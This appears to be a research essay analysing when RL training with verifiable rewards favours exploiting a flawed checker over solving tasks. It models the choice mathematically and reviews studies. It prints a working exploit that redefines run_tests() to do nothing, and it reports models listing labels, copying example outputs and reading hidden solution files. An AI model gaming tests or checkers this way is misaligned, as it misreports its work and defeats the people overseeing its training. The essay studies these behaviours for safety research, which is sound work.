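# Expected reward from solving a task and from exploiting its checker as tasks get harder

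## Training on a checker's verdict and the two ways to pass

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer to a mathematics or coding problem, the program accepts or rejects it, and training makes accepted answers more likely. Developers use it mainly to improve models' reasoning.

A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a model's answers. Much of the literature calls it a verifier, and in some set-ups it is a second language model. Training uses only the checker's verdict, so an answer can earn reward either by solving the problem or by exploiting a flaw in the checker to pass without solving it, which researchers call reward hacking. A common argument is that training should drift toward the exploit as problems get harder, because honest solutions pass less often while the exploit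 keeps passing. Whether that follows depends on how training turns verdicts into changes in the model.

### A round of training

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model. Earlier recipes trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer and used its scores as the reward. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. (The fixed reward was 10, but using 1 simplifies the arithmetic without changing the logic.) For mathematics problems, the function extracts the final answer from the text and compares it with the known one. For code, the checker runs the model's program against tests, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes.

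In each round of training, the training program draws a batch of problems, the model writes several answers to each, and the checker scores them. An update then shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) calls this last step the most important fact about the cycle. It matters for exploits because an exploit that becomes slightly more likely in one round turns up more often in the next, where the checker can reward it again.

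The reward is defined by whether an answer is correct, but a program can only compute whether the answer passes its test. Higher reward means progress on the task only to the extent that the test passes correct answers and fails incorrect ones.

### One problem, two passing answers

A coding set-up from *Steering RL Training*, a write-up of experiments on reward hacking, shows how a model can pass a checker without solving the task. The model gets a problem from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. The prompt names run_tests() as the function that will grade the solution, but the model doesn't get to see its code. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the same set-up and prints a full example. The problem gives three positive integers and asks for the largest number that can be made by writing them in binary and joining them in some order. For 1, 2 and 3, the best order is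 3, 1, 2, which gives 11110, or 30.

An honest answer can simply try all six orders:

```python
from itertools import permutations

class Solution:
    def maxGoodNumber(self, nums):
        best = 0
        for order in permutations(nums):
            bits = "".join(bin(n)[2:] for n in order)
            best = max(best, int(bits, 2))
        return best
```

An exploit can be shorter:

```python
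class Solution:
    def maxGoodNumber(self, nums):
        return 0

def run_tests():
    pass
```

The checker first loads its own run_tests(), which typically holds dozens of test cases and raises an error if any of them fails. It then loads the model's code and calls run_tests(). Python uses the most recent definition of a name. The honest answer leaves the original function in place and passes all its test cases. The exploit redefines run_tests() to do nothing, so no error appears and the checker records a pass. Both answers earn a reward of 1, even though the exploit's result of 0 is wrong for every possible input.

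This is a realistic mistake, and defining the tests in a setup block that runs before the model's code is enough to make it. In training experiments with this loophole, models also wrote less blatant exploits, such as a run_tests() that prints the results instead of checking them, or one that checks only the simple examples from the problem statement.

The replacement function has nothing to do with binary numbers, so the same two lines would pass on any other problem in the set, however hard. Other exploits have to be rewritten for each problem. In a second set-up from Deng and colleagues, the checker also accepts any answer that passes the examples printed in the prompt, so the model can copy the example outputs into its code. For a problem about coloring a grid, one answer returned 3, 6 and 580986 for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else.

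Some answers solve the task correctly but also overwrite run_tests(). *Steering RL Training* classifies these as correct answers with an attempted hack, while Deng and colleagues count them as hacks if the new function is harmful, for instance if it would pass a placeholder solution that always returns 0. For the argument about difficulty, we can set this overlap aside and consider only two kinds of answer. An honest attempt is meant to do the task as intended, whether or not it passes, and an exploit is meant to be accepted without doing the task.

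### Hard for whom

Difficulty here depends on both the task and the model. A problem can be trivial for a large model and nearly hopeless for a small one, and a few hundred rounds of training can change which it is for a given model. The measure of difficulty is the honest success rate *s*, the chance that an honest attempt by the model at the task passes the checker. A task is easy for a model if three attempts in four pass (*s* = 0.75) and hard if one in 500 passes (*s* = 0.002), regardless of how difficult a human programmer would find it.

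Researchers estimate this rate by sampling. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 answers to each problem from the model before any reinforcement learning, then ordered the problems from easy to hard by the share of answers that were correct. That share is taken over all answers, including exploits, but it nearly equals *s* while exploits are rare.

A hard task differs from an impossible one. If a faulty test contradicts the problem statement, no honest answer can pass, so *s* is exactly zero for every model and no amount of practice will raise it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which coding agents often exploited the tests when the task was impossible. That is evidence about what models do when honest attempts can't earn reward. On a hard but possible task, honest attempts sometimes earn reward, and training can reinforce them when they do. Impossible tasks also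 make it less clear what counts as cheating, since a model that sees a wrong expected output may take it as part of the instructions. *Steering RL Training* excluded incorrect tests for that reason.

Failed attempts alone can't distinguish a very hard task from an impossible one. If an honest attempt passes with probability *s* of one in 10,000, about 90 percent of runs of 1,024 honest attempts will contain no pass, as would every such run on an impossible task. Telling the two apart requires inspecting the tests or having a reference solution known to pass them.

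### From verdicts to an update

RLVR normally uses a policy-gradient method, "policy" being the field's word for the model as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. The procedure samples an answer and compares its reward with some reference level. If the reward is above that level, the update makes the answer more likely, and if it is below, less likely, in proportion to the gap. In symbols, close to the form that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds on:

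$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y* is the sampled answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives it. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make *y* more likely. The reward is *r*, and the reference level *b* is called the baseline. The formula has no term for how the answer earned its reward.

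The baseline *b* does not change what the model learns on average over many samples, provided *b* does not depend on the particular answer. The probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so pushing every one of them by the same amount cancels out. The baseline does change individual updates. A failed answer has no effect when *b* = 0, but its probability is pushed down when *b* = 0.5. A good baseline reduces the noise in these updates, which is substantial when rewards are all 0 or 1.

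Older methods trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward and used the prediction as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Each answer then gets an advantage, its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

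$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage replaces *r* − *b* in the update. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and the run_tests() experiments mostly used 16. A group of eight is small enough to work through by hand, so suppose the model writes eight answers to the binary-number problem. One is honest and correct, one replaces run_tests(), and six are honest but wrong.

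| Answer | What it does | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solves the problem | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Replaces run_tests() | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 3 to 8 | Try to solve it and fail | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The squared distances from it sum to 2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625 = 1.5. Dividing by eight gives a variance of 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The solution and the exploit each get an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, so the update makes both more likely and the six honest failures less likely.

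As *DeepSeekMath* defines it, GRPO assigns an answer's advantage to every token in that answer (a token is roughly a word or piece of a word). In answer 2, the useless line that returns 0 gets the same positive advantage as the function that earned the pass. A cap limits how much the training objective can gain from changing any one token's probability relative to the model that wrote the answers. Verma puts this cap at typically about 20 percent in either direction.

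Each answer is compared only with other answers to the same problem, so, as Verma points out, the group average already accounts for the problem's difficulty. A single pass on a hard problem is far above the average, and a single failure on an easy one is far below it. If all eight answers fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

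Many recipes add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty lowers the training objective as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the starting model. It discourages the model from moving toward honest solutions as well as toward exploits, and Lambert notes that many RLVR recipes now leave it out.

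### The argument in its usual form

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), an account of small-scale experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect, briefly argues that once the explicit task becomes too hard, reward hacking becomes the main way to get more reward. Deng and colleagues found that exploits took over early when they trained on easy problems first. In a related argument, they suggest this may have happened because that ordering leaves the hard problems for late in training, when correct answers are scarce and compete only weakly with exploits the model has already found.

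In an example with invented numbers, an honest attempt at an easy problem passes nine times in ten. An answer that replaces run_tests() passes eight times in ten, because the model sometimes gets the replacement code wrong. Solving the problem therefore earns more on average. On a harder problem, the honest attempt passes one time in 20. The exploit doesn't depend on the problem's difficulty, so it still passes eight times in ten and earns sixteen times as much on average as trying to solve the problem. Policy gradient raises the probability of answers that earn more than the baseline, so training moves the model toward the exploit, and more strongly as tasks get harder.

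Not all published results support this. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) divides earlier work into two groups. One finds that RLVR works despite a fair amount of checker error and that any hacking was already present in the starting model, while the other finds that training amplifies hacking. According to Prime Intellect, training amplifies an exploit only if the exploit's payoff varies among the answers in a batch, the model has a nonzero chance of producing it at the start, and the legitimate task does not provide the stronger learning signal.

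Written out in full, with *k* for the exploit success rate (the chance that an exploit passes, given that the model tries it), the argument needs these premises:

1. The comparison that decides which kind of answer grows is *s* against *k*, the chance of passing per attempt. How often the model makes each kind of attempt does not alter the outcome.
2. Rare rewards get no special treatment. A kind of answer that passes once in 500 attempts pulls on the model in plain proportion to that rate, even though most groups contain no pass of that kind.
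3. The model does try the exploit. Policy gradient acts only on answers that the model has sampled.
4. The exploit works on every task, at about the same rate on hard ones as on easy ones.
5. Honest success stays where it is while training runs, so that a task which starts out hard remains hard.
6. Only a pass earns anything, and all passes earn the same. A program that gets halfway gets no credit, and an exploit costs nothing extra when it fails.

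## The comparison stated exactly

In the simplest model that captures the argument, the language model makes one choice per task. It writes an exploit with probability *e* and otherwise makes an honest attempt. As before, exploits succeed at rate *k* and honest attempts at rate *s*. Real language models choose one token at a time and can fail honestly in many ways, but the argument doesn't depend on those details. The simplified model also holds *s* and *k* fixed, although in practice *s* changes during training.

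### One choice and its update

The share of answers that pass is

$$V = (1-e)\,s + e\,k$$

With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise, *V* is also the expected reward. Its slope in *e* is *k* − *s*. On the harder problem in the earlier example (*s* = 0.05, *k* = 0.8), moving a tenth of all answers from honest attempts to exploits raises the pass rate by 0.075.

Training adjusts *e* only indirectly, through the network's parameters. A convenient stand-in for those parameters is the log-odds of exploiting, *z* = ln(*e*/(1 − *e*)), which can take any value and which gives *de*/*dz* = *e*(1 − *e*). Policy gradient needs the derivative of the log-probability of whatever the model sampled. For an exploit that derivative is 1 − *e*, and for an honest attempt it is −*e*. Exploits turn up with probability *e* and beat the baseline *b* by *k* − *b* on average, while honest attempts turn up with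 probability 1 − *e* and beat it by *s* − *b*. The average update is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] \;\propto\; e(1-e)(k-b) - (1-e)e(s-b) \;=\; e(1-e)(k-s)$$

The baseline cancels. The factor *e*(1 − *e*) is positive whenever the model makes both kinds of attempt at least occasionally, so the sign of the update depends only on *k* − *s*, the difference in success per attempt. (The derivation uses plain policy gradient and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.)

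The speed is proportional to *e*(1 − *e*), which peaks at one quarter when *e* is one half and is roughly *e* when the exploit is rare. For the same task and reward, an exploit that appears in one answer in 100 is therefore reinforced about ten times as strongly as one that appears in one answer in 1,000.

If we treat training as continuous and measure time in units that absorb the step size, exploits take about 108/(*k* − *s*) to grow from 1 percent of attempts to 50 percent. Growing from 1 to 10 percent takes 95 of those 108 units. The exploit rate can therefore stay low for most of a run and then rise quickly, with no change in the incentive. Growth slows again near the top, where the remaining share of honest attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/time. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) derives the same slowdown for a choice among any number of options.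 The size of an update depends on the probability of the sampled option and on how concentrated the policy already is.

### Where the crossing point falls

The crossing point is the difficulty at which *s* equals *k*, and it depends heavily on how reliable the exploit is. The table gives *k* − *s* for an exploit that passes 90% of the time and for one that passes 40% of the time.

| Honest success rate *s* | Reliable exploit, *k* = 0.9 | Unreliable exploit, *k* = 0.4 |
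|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.55 |
| 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| 0.20 | +0.70 | +0.20 |
| 0.05 | +0.85 | +0.35 |
| 0 | +0.90 | +0.40 |

The reliable exploit and an honest attempt have equal expected reward at *s* = 0.9. Training therefore already favors the exploit on a task that the model solves six times in ten, which few people would call hard. The usual story, that the exploit becomes favored only once tasks get hard, is mostly wrong for this exploit. The model has little left to learn from a task it solves nine times in ten, because more than two in five groups of eight honest attempts would pass entirely and produce no update. On nearly every task from which the model can still learn, training favors the exploit from the start.

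Difficulty still changes the speed, but the effect is limited. Lowering *s* from 0.6 to 0.05 nearly triples the gap. Going from there to an impossible task adds only about 6 percent more, because the gap can never exceed *k*. Once *s* is 0.6, making the task harder, even impossible, changes the speed less than a tenfold difference in how often the model tries the exploit.

As the argument describes, training makes the unreliable exploit less likely at *s* = 0.6 and more likely at *s* = 0.2. A switch at moderate difficulty therefore requires an exploit that often fails, either because the model carries it out incorrectly or because the checker catches it.

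*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors, reports how often language models used as judges accept empty answers, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 percent of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 percent, GPT-4o 14.6 percent and o1 6.0 percent. With the Llama judge, an empty answer has a higher expected reward than honest work on any task the model passes less than about 81 percent of the time. With o1, this is true only below about 6 percent. The exploit is the same in both cases, so changing the judge is enough to move the crossing point across most of the range of difficulty. Individual acceptance rates behind these averages were as high as 95.1 percent, and the review warns that larger judges are not reliably safer.

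### When the exploit gets harder too

A constant *k* suits the answer that replaces run_tests(), but not an exploit that has to produce something plausible. Suppose a program guesses the outputs of hidden tests from a pattern in the printed examples. It might pass fairly often when the outputs are small whole numbers, and almost never when they are long strings. If *s* drops from 0.6 to 0.05 across a set of tasks while *k* drops from 0.3 to 0.01, the honest attempt has the higher expected reward at both ends and no crossing occurs. A crossing requires honest success to fall below exploit success, which may also be falling. Models also don't always exploit more on harder problems. In Countdown-Code, a testbed by Khalifa and colleagues, they exploited less.

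*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how model judges' acceptance of answers changes with difficulty. In the study, 15 models judged one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems without seeing the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues measured each problem's difficulty by the average share of attempts that got it right. The judges accepted correct answers less often as problems got harder, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no consistent trend. With such a judge, difficulty lowers *s* in two ways, because the model finds fewer correct answers and the judge rejects a larger share of them. The study also found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. All the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, though, so these results may not apply to answers built to fool the judge.

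A lenient judge also helps honest attempts, which the simple version of the argument overlooks. Honest success *s* counts every honest attempt that passes, including wrong ones that slip through. If the model solves a share *p* of its honest attempts, and the judge accepts correct answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *f*, then

$$s = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

As the chance of solving the task approaches zero, *s* falls only to *f*. *Checking the Checkers* cites a model judge with 33.6 percent false positives on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. If that figure is the share of wrong answers accepted, honest failures still earn reward about a third of the time, and an exploit must pass more often than that to have the higher expected reward, however hard the task is. A program that compares final answers with a known solution rewards honest failures much less often.

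### Models that list the labels

Inductive reasoning tasks offer an exploit whose success barely depends on difficulty. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that describes trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the model's output gives the listed trains the right labels, so a model can pass by writing out that train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, and so on, without finding any rule. To catch such lists, the researchers also ran each answer on the same task with the trains and cars renamed, where a real rule still works but a list of the original names fails.

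The tasks come in four tiers of 250. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of tasks the model solved with a real rule, and the second is the number of tasks it passed by a shortcut.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 | 77%, 3 | 50%, 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 100%, 0 | 100%, 1 | 74%, 23 | 44%, 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 100%, 0 | 85%, 0 | 26%, 0 | 8%, 0 |
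| GPT-5 Nano | 99%, 0 | 74%, 37 | 12%, 147 | 3%, 184 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 99%, 0 | 68%, 0 | 11%, 0 | 2%, 0 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 81%, 2 | 60%, 1 | 11%, 3 | 2%, 7 |

GPT-5 Nano fits the comparison well. A correctly written list always passes, so *k* is close to 1 and the gap is roughly 1 − *s*: almost nothing in the basic tier and large in the hard one. Its shortcuts rise in step. (The solved percentage understates *s* where shortcuts are common, since it counts all answers. In the hard tier, Nano's 66 other answers include seven or eight real solutions, about one in nine.)

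The other rows fit less well. Olmo-3 32B solves almost exactly the same share of tasks as Nano in every tier but never takes the shortcut. GPT-5 mini's exploitation rose along with its honest success. At low effort it solved 8 percent of the hard tasks and took no shortcuts, while at high effort it solved 44 percent and took 59. Helff and colleagues suggest that extra thinking gives the model more chances to find the exploit. Across all models, they count 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones, but Nano alone produced 331 of those 458.

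These counts describe finished models, whose training tasks are partly unknown, but a separate experiment gives direct evidence about the incentive. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the flawed checker and one by the version that renames the trains. In the first copy, the flawed checker's reward and the reward for real rules rose together until around step 250, then separated to a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy showed almost no gap. The flawed reward was therefore enough to produce the shortcut, but the reward curves combine all levels of difficulty, so they can't show whether the hard tasks drove the change.

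### What "training favors the exploit" can mean

People who say that hard tasks lead models to cheat can mean that the highest-reward policy exploits the checker, that the next training update makes exploiting more likely, or that the model estimates its chances and chooses to exploit. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

In the one-choice model, *V* is linear in *e*, so the highest-reward policy is *e* = 1 if *k* exceeds *s* and *e* = 0 if *s* exceeds *k*. Training may not reach that policy, since a model that never samples the exploit receives no update toward it.

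*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a true reward and its stand-in hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Here the stand-in is the checker's verdict, and the true reward can be the share of correct solutions. On a single task with one choice, and counting every honest pass as correct, the two rewards are hackable exactly when *k* exceeds *s*. More exploitation then raises the pass rate and lowers the share of correct solutions. When *s* exceeds *k*, more exploitation lowers both, so the two rewards never rank policies in opposite orders.

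Adding a second task breaks this neat match. Take an easy task with *s* = 0.9, a harder one with *s* = 0.5, and an exploit with *k* = 0.4 on both, so that honest work earns more on each task. Now compare two policies:

- Policy A is honest on the easy task and always exploits on the harder one. It passes 65 percent of the time and solves 45 percent of the tasks.
- Policy B exploits on 40 percent of its attempts at the easy task and is always honest on the harder one. It passes 60 percent of the time and solves 52 percent.

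A scores higher than B under the checker but lower under the true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable. But the best policy under either reward is fully honest, and every update in the one-choice model lowers exploitation on both tasks.

The condition for hackability is therefore very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include any region in which all the probabilities can vary slightly in every direction, then two rewards that never disagree must rank every policy identically, unless one of them is constant across those policies. The result still holds when the policies are limited to those that are nearly optimal under the stand-in. They also prove that safe, imperfect stand-ins exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that second theorem by requiring that the policies, when described by how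 often they take each action, not all lie on a single line. Policies that differ only in *e* on one task lie on such a line, which is why the two rewards there either agree completely or conflict completely.

The theorems make no assumption about the path that training takes. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Hackability establishes only that a worse policy with a higher score exists, which is not enough to support the argument about difficulty.

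### What the next update does

The claim about the next update is local. It concerns whether training raises or lowers the log-odds of exploiting at the model's current *e*. In the one-choice model, training raises them when *k* > *s* and lowers them when *k* < *s*. Since *s* is fixed in that model, every update that raises exploitation also lowers the number of correct solutions, even as the reward increases.

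Parameters in a real network affect many answers at once. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyzes this general case for a fixed checker that never rejects a correct answer. It splits the growth in the log-odds of accepted errors against correct answers into two terms. The first, called hack bias, is never negative and grows with the share of accepted answers that are already wrong. The second depends on how the network's parameters connect the different kinds of answer. It speeds up exploitation if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct answers. If those changes work against accepted errors, it can cancel or outweigh hack bias.

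The general condition reduces to *k* > *s* when there is a single adjustable number, *z*, but it need not when there are many parameters. Suppose training on honest solutions teaches a model to write tidier code with helper functions, and that habit also makes it more likely to define its own run_tests(). The update could then raise the exploit's share more than the difference in success rates implies. Practice at careful problem-solving could instead make the exploit rarer. Comparing *s* and *k* gives the reward's direct effect on the choice between the two kinds of answer, but doesn't include these side effects.

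The same paper gives a condition for the pattern usually called reward hacking, in which reward rises while correctness falls. The loss from accepted answers shifting toward errors has to exceed the gain from more answers being accepted. The condition can hold at one point in training and fail at another.

### Whether the model weighs the odds

The update does not require the model to know any of this, because the reward only scales the change to the parameters. If passing answers happened to begin with a comment line, training would strengthen the comment line too, but that would not show that the model wanted comment lines for the sake of reward. Similarly, a model could learn to replace run_tests() in every answer without representing a checker, a probability or a reward.

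Language models, however, have already been trained on a lot of text about tests, grading and cheating when reinforcement learning starts. Some of their early answers may include reasoning about how the checker works, and when an answer like that passes, training strengthens the reasoning along with the rest of the answer. So a model may learn to compare its chances of solving the task and of exploiting the checker, but this doesn't follow from *k* > *s*.

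One way to look for it is to vary a task's difficulty without any training in between. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with three puzzles: the word game Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding 15-puzzle. Each came with a mock file system that held a hidden solution file and the game's source code, which contained a planted bug. In Wordle, the bug filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word. The researchers made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, the Tower of Hanoi by going from three disks to seven, and the 15-puzzle by shuffling it more. Five models played ten games at each setting. For most models and games, the share of games with an exploit rose steadily with difficulty.

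Part of this rise could occur because bigger towers and more thoroughly shuffled boards usually take more moves, which gives a model more chances to look around the files. Wordle doesn't have this problem, because its harder versions allow fewer guesses. Some of the written reasoning also refers to the odds of solving the task. While searching the files for the word, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that "a direct deduction seems unlikely with only one guess remaining."

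Models also responded to how hard the exploit was. Exploitation fell when Roth and colleagues hid the solution file deeper among decoys and finally encrypted it. Two models read the file every time when the prompt told them where it was, but never did in any of the harder settings.

These responses are consistent with models weighing the odds. But instructions to play fair also reduced exploitation, although they changed neither the difficulty of the puzzle nor the usefulness of the file. In one trace, Gemini rejected the short-guess trick because it broke the rules, then looked for the stored word instead. Earlier training could also explain the pattern. If exploits earned the most reward on hard tasks during training, a model might have learned to exploit when a task looks hard, without weighing the odds. Roth and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity,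 which their method still counts as a hack.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for such knowledge as it formed. They trained coding models with GRPO against an incomplete set of tests that the models could beat in three ways, one of which was returning an object that compares as equal to anything. At intervals they showed the model fixed answers and asked whether each one solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and what flaw in the tests might explain that. Two other language models scored the replies.

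In the main 14-billion-parameter model, the ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' threshold around step 27, the ability to predict the tests' verdict around step 47, and reasoning about the flaw around step 103. Sustained exploitation began around step 164. The order of these events is more informative than the exact number of steps between them and exploitation, because thresholds on a judged score and on the exploit rate measure different things.

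The early steps show that an update can favor an exploit even when the model isn't deliberately cheating. In an example from step 40, the model used the always-equal object and treated it as a legitimate solution. When asked about a fixed set of exploits at that stage, it defended them as correct 82 percent of the time. By step 200 it did so only 14 percent of the time, and in 74 percent of cases it acknowledged that the answer was wrong. The checker rewarded passing exploits the same way throughout.

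Beigi and colleagues then copied the model at around step 180 and changed the reward. With a complete set of tests, exploitation dropped from 40 percent to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, yet the model's replies still showed nearly as much knowledge of the flaws. When the flawed tests returned, exploitation rose to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The researchers say the faster rise is consistent with the model's lasting knowledge of the flaws. Under the one-choice model, restarting from 3 percent rather than a lower rate may also have contributed. If *k* − *s* was the same throughout, an original starting rate of about four in 1,000 would be enough to produce the whole difference.

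A more direct test was to remove the internal activity associated with these three abilities. That lowered the exploit rate by 26 percentage points, while ordinary coding accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. So the knowledge appears to contribute to the behavior. But none of the questions covered how likely an honest attempt was to pass, so they address only the exploit's side of the comparison.

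Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, come closer to addressing the expected reward from solving the task honestly. They used stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating, to extract a pattern of internal activity that grows as failures accumulate. They then strengthened or weakened it while Qwen3.6-27B worked on coding tasks with contradictory tests. Weakening the pattern cut cheating from 97 to 39 percent on one task, and strengthening it raised cheating from 41 to 87 percent on another. Throughout that range the model kept recognizing that the tests were impossible to satisfy, so its stated view of its chances of solving the task honestly did not change, even though its behavior changed a great deal. The main difference was how long it kept trying honest fixes.

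Harder tasks could therefore lead to more exploitation because failures accumulate, without the model comparing its chance of solving the task with its chance of exploiting the checker. This link varies between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was about as strong in runs that failed without cheating as in runs that cheated.

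## Success per attempt and share of rewarded answers

In the one-choice model, training favors the exploit whenever *k* exceeds *s*, however rarely the model tries it. "The chance of passing by exploit" can mean either *k*, the chance that an exploit passes once the model has tried it, or *ek*, the chance that an answer sampled from the model is a passing exploit. If an exploit almost always works but the model almost never writes it, *k* is high and *ek* is tiny, so the point at which exploits overtake honest work can depend on which meaning is used.

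### Two crossings from the same numbers

Suppose an exploit passes nine times in ten and the model tries it in one answer in 100, so *k* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.01. In 1,000 answers to one task, the model tries the exploit ten times and nine of those answers pass. The other 990 are honest attempts, of which 990*s* pass, where *s* is the model's honest success rate on the task. An honest attempt and an exploit attempt are equally likely to pass when *s* = 0.9, but they produce equal numbers of rewarded answers only when 990*s* = 9, or *s* ≈ 0.009.

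The exploit share of rewarded answers, *q*, is

$$q = \frac{ek}{ek + (1-e)s}$$

| Honest success rate *s* | Passing exploits per 1,000 answers | Honest passes per 1,000 answers | Exploit share *q* | *k* − *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 891 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 594 | 1.5% | +0.30 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% | +0.85 |
| 0.0091 | 9 | 9 | 50% | +0.89 |
| 0.002 | 9 | 2 | 82% | +0.90 |

As *s* falls from 0.05 to 0.002, the gap *k* − *s* barely changes, but exploits rise from 15 to 82 percent of rewarded answers. At *s* = 0.05, someone reading the rewarded answers early in training would see mostly honest work, even though an exploit earns 18 times as much per attempt as an honest try. The value of *s* at which exploits make up half of the rewarded answers also depends on *e*. If the model tried the exploit in one answer in 1,000, that value would be about 0.0009. Solving and exploiting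 would still earn the same per attempt at *s* = 0.9.

### One tendency or many separate answers

Which comparison matters depends on what an update can change. The one-choice model has a single adjustable number, the general tendency to exploit. Raising it lowers the probability of every honest attempt by the same proportion, whether the attempt is correct or not. Only the average success rate of honest attempts therefore matters, so the relevant comparison is between *k* and *s*.

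At the other extreme, the model has a separate adjustable score for every possible answer, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities (each probability is proportional to the exponential of its score). With a deterministic checker, a given answer to a given task always passes or always fails. A correct program and a passing exploit both earn 1. On a hard task, *s* is low because the model writes many failing programs, and here an update can make those programs less likely while making the correct one more likely.

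Both cases follow from one formula. If answer *i* has probability $\pi_i$ and reward $r_i$, the slope of the pass rate *V* in that answer's score is $\pi_i(r_i - V)$. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two options by subtracting one slope from the other:

$$\pi_1(r_1 - V) - \pi_2(r_2 - V)$$

Let the only options be "exploit", with average reward *k*, and "attempt honestly", with average reward *s*. The difference then works out to 2*e*(1 − *e*)(*k* − *s*), which has the same sign as before. (The 2 appears because two scores move instead of one.) Now let the options be two particular answers that both pass, so that both rewards are 1. The difference becomes

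$$(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V)$$

and its sign depends only on which answer is more common at the moment.

For the task with *s* = 0.05, the two cases predict opposite outcomes. If the model chooses among one correct answer (probability 0.0495), one passing exploit (0.009) and one failing answer (the rest), both passing answers gain probability at first because the failing answer loses it, but the correct one gains faster. Following the exact gradient until 99 percent of answers pass reduces the exploit share of rewarded answers from 15 percent to about 0.6 percent. On the task with *s* = 0.002, the exploit starts out more likely than the correct answer, and the same calculation ends with exploits making up 99.7 percent of rewarded answers. Under the one-choice model, both tasks would move toward near-total exploitation.

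That calculation groups all correct solutions together, which overstates the advantage of honest work. Suppose the 49.5 honest passes per 1,000 attempts come from 20 different programs, each equally common. Each program then appears about 2.5 times per 1,000, compared with nine times for the exploit, so the exploit gains on every one of them even though it starts with only 15 percent of the rewards. Six equally common solutions would be enough to produce this effect. An exploit that uses the same two lines every time therefore has an advantage over one that the model must rewrite for each task.

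Real networks lie somewhere between these extremes. Two programs that use the same algorithm share most of the computation that produces them, so raising the probability of one tends to raise the probability of the other. Replacing run_tests() can likewise be partly a general habit and partly a specific string. Neither comparison is right for all training, so anyone making a claim about the crossing point needs to specify which comparison they are using.

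### How small leads grow

Policy gradient favors the more common of two equally rewarded answers because it learns from the model's own samples. The more common answer appears in more groups and gets more updates. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) isolates this effect by comparing two objectives for a pair of rewarded actions. Basic policy gradient maximizes the sum of their probabilities, which scales each action's update by its current probability. Maximum likelihood, the usual objective for imitating examples, maximizes the sum of their log-probabilities, which removes that scaling.

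In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) simulated the effect with a policy over 20 possible outputs, three of which earned reward. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, five times from each of three starting points. When the rewarded outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most common one came to dominate in all five runs. The same happened with a much smaller initial lead, at 1.5:1.2:1. When the rewarded outputs started equal, one still came to dominate in every run, but which one depended on chance. One output dominated in three runs, and the other two dominated in one run each.

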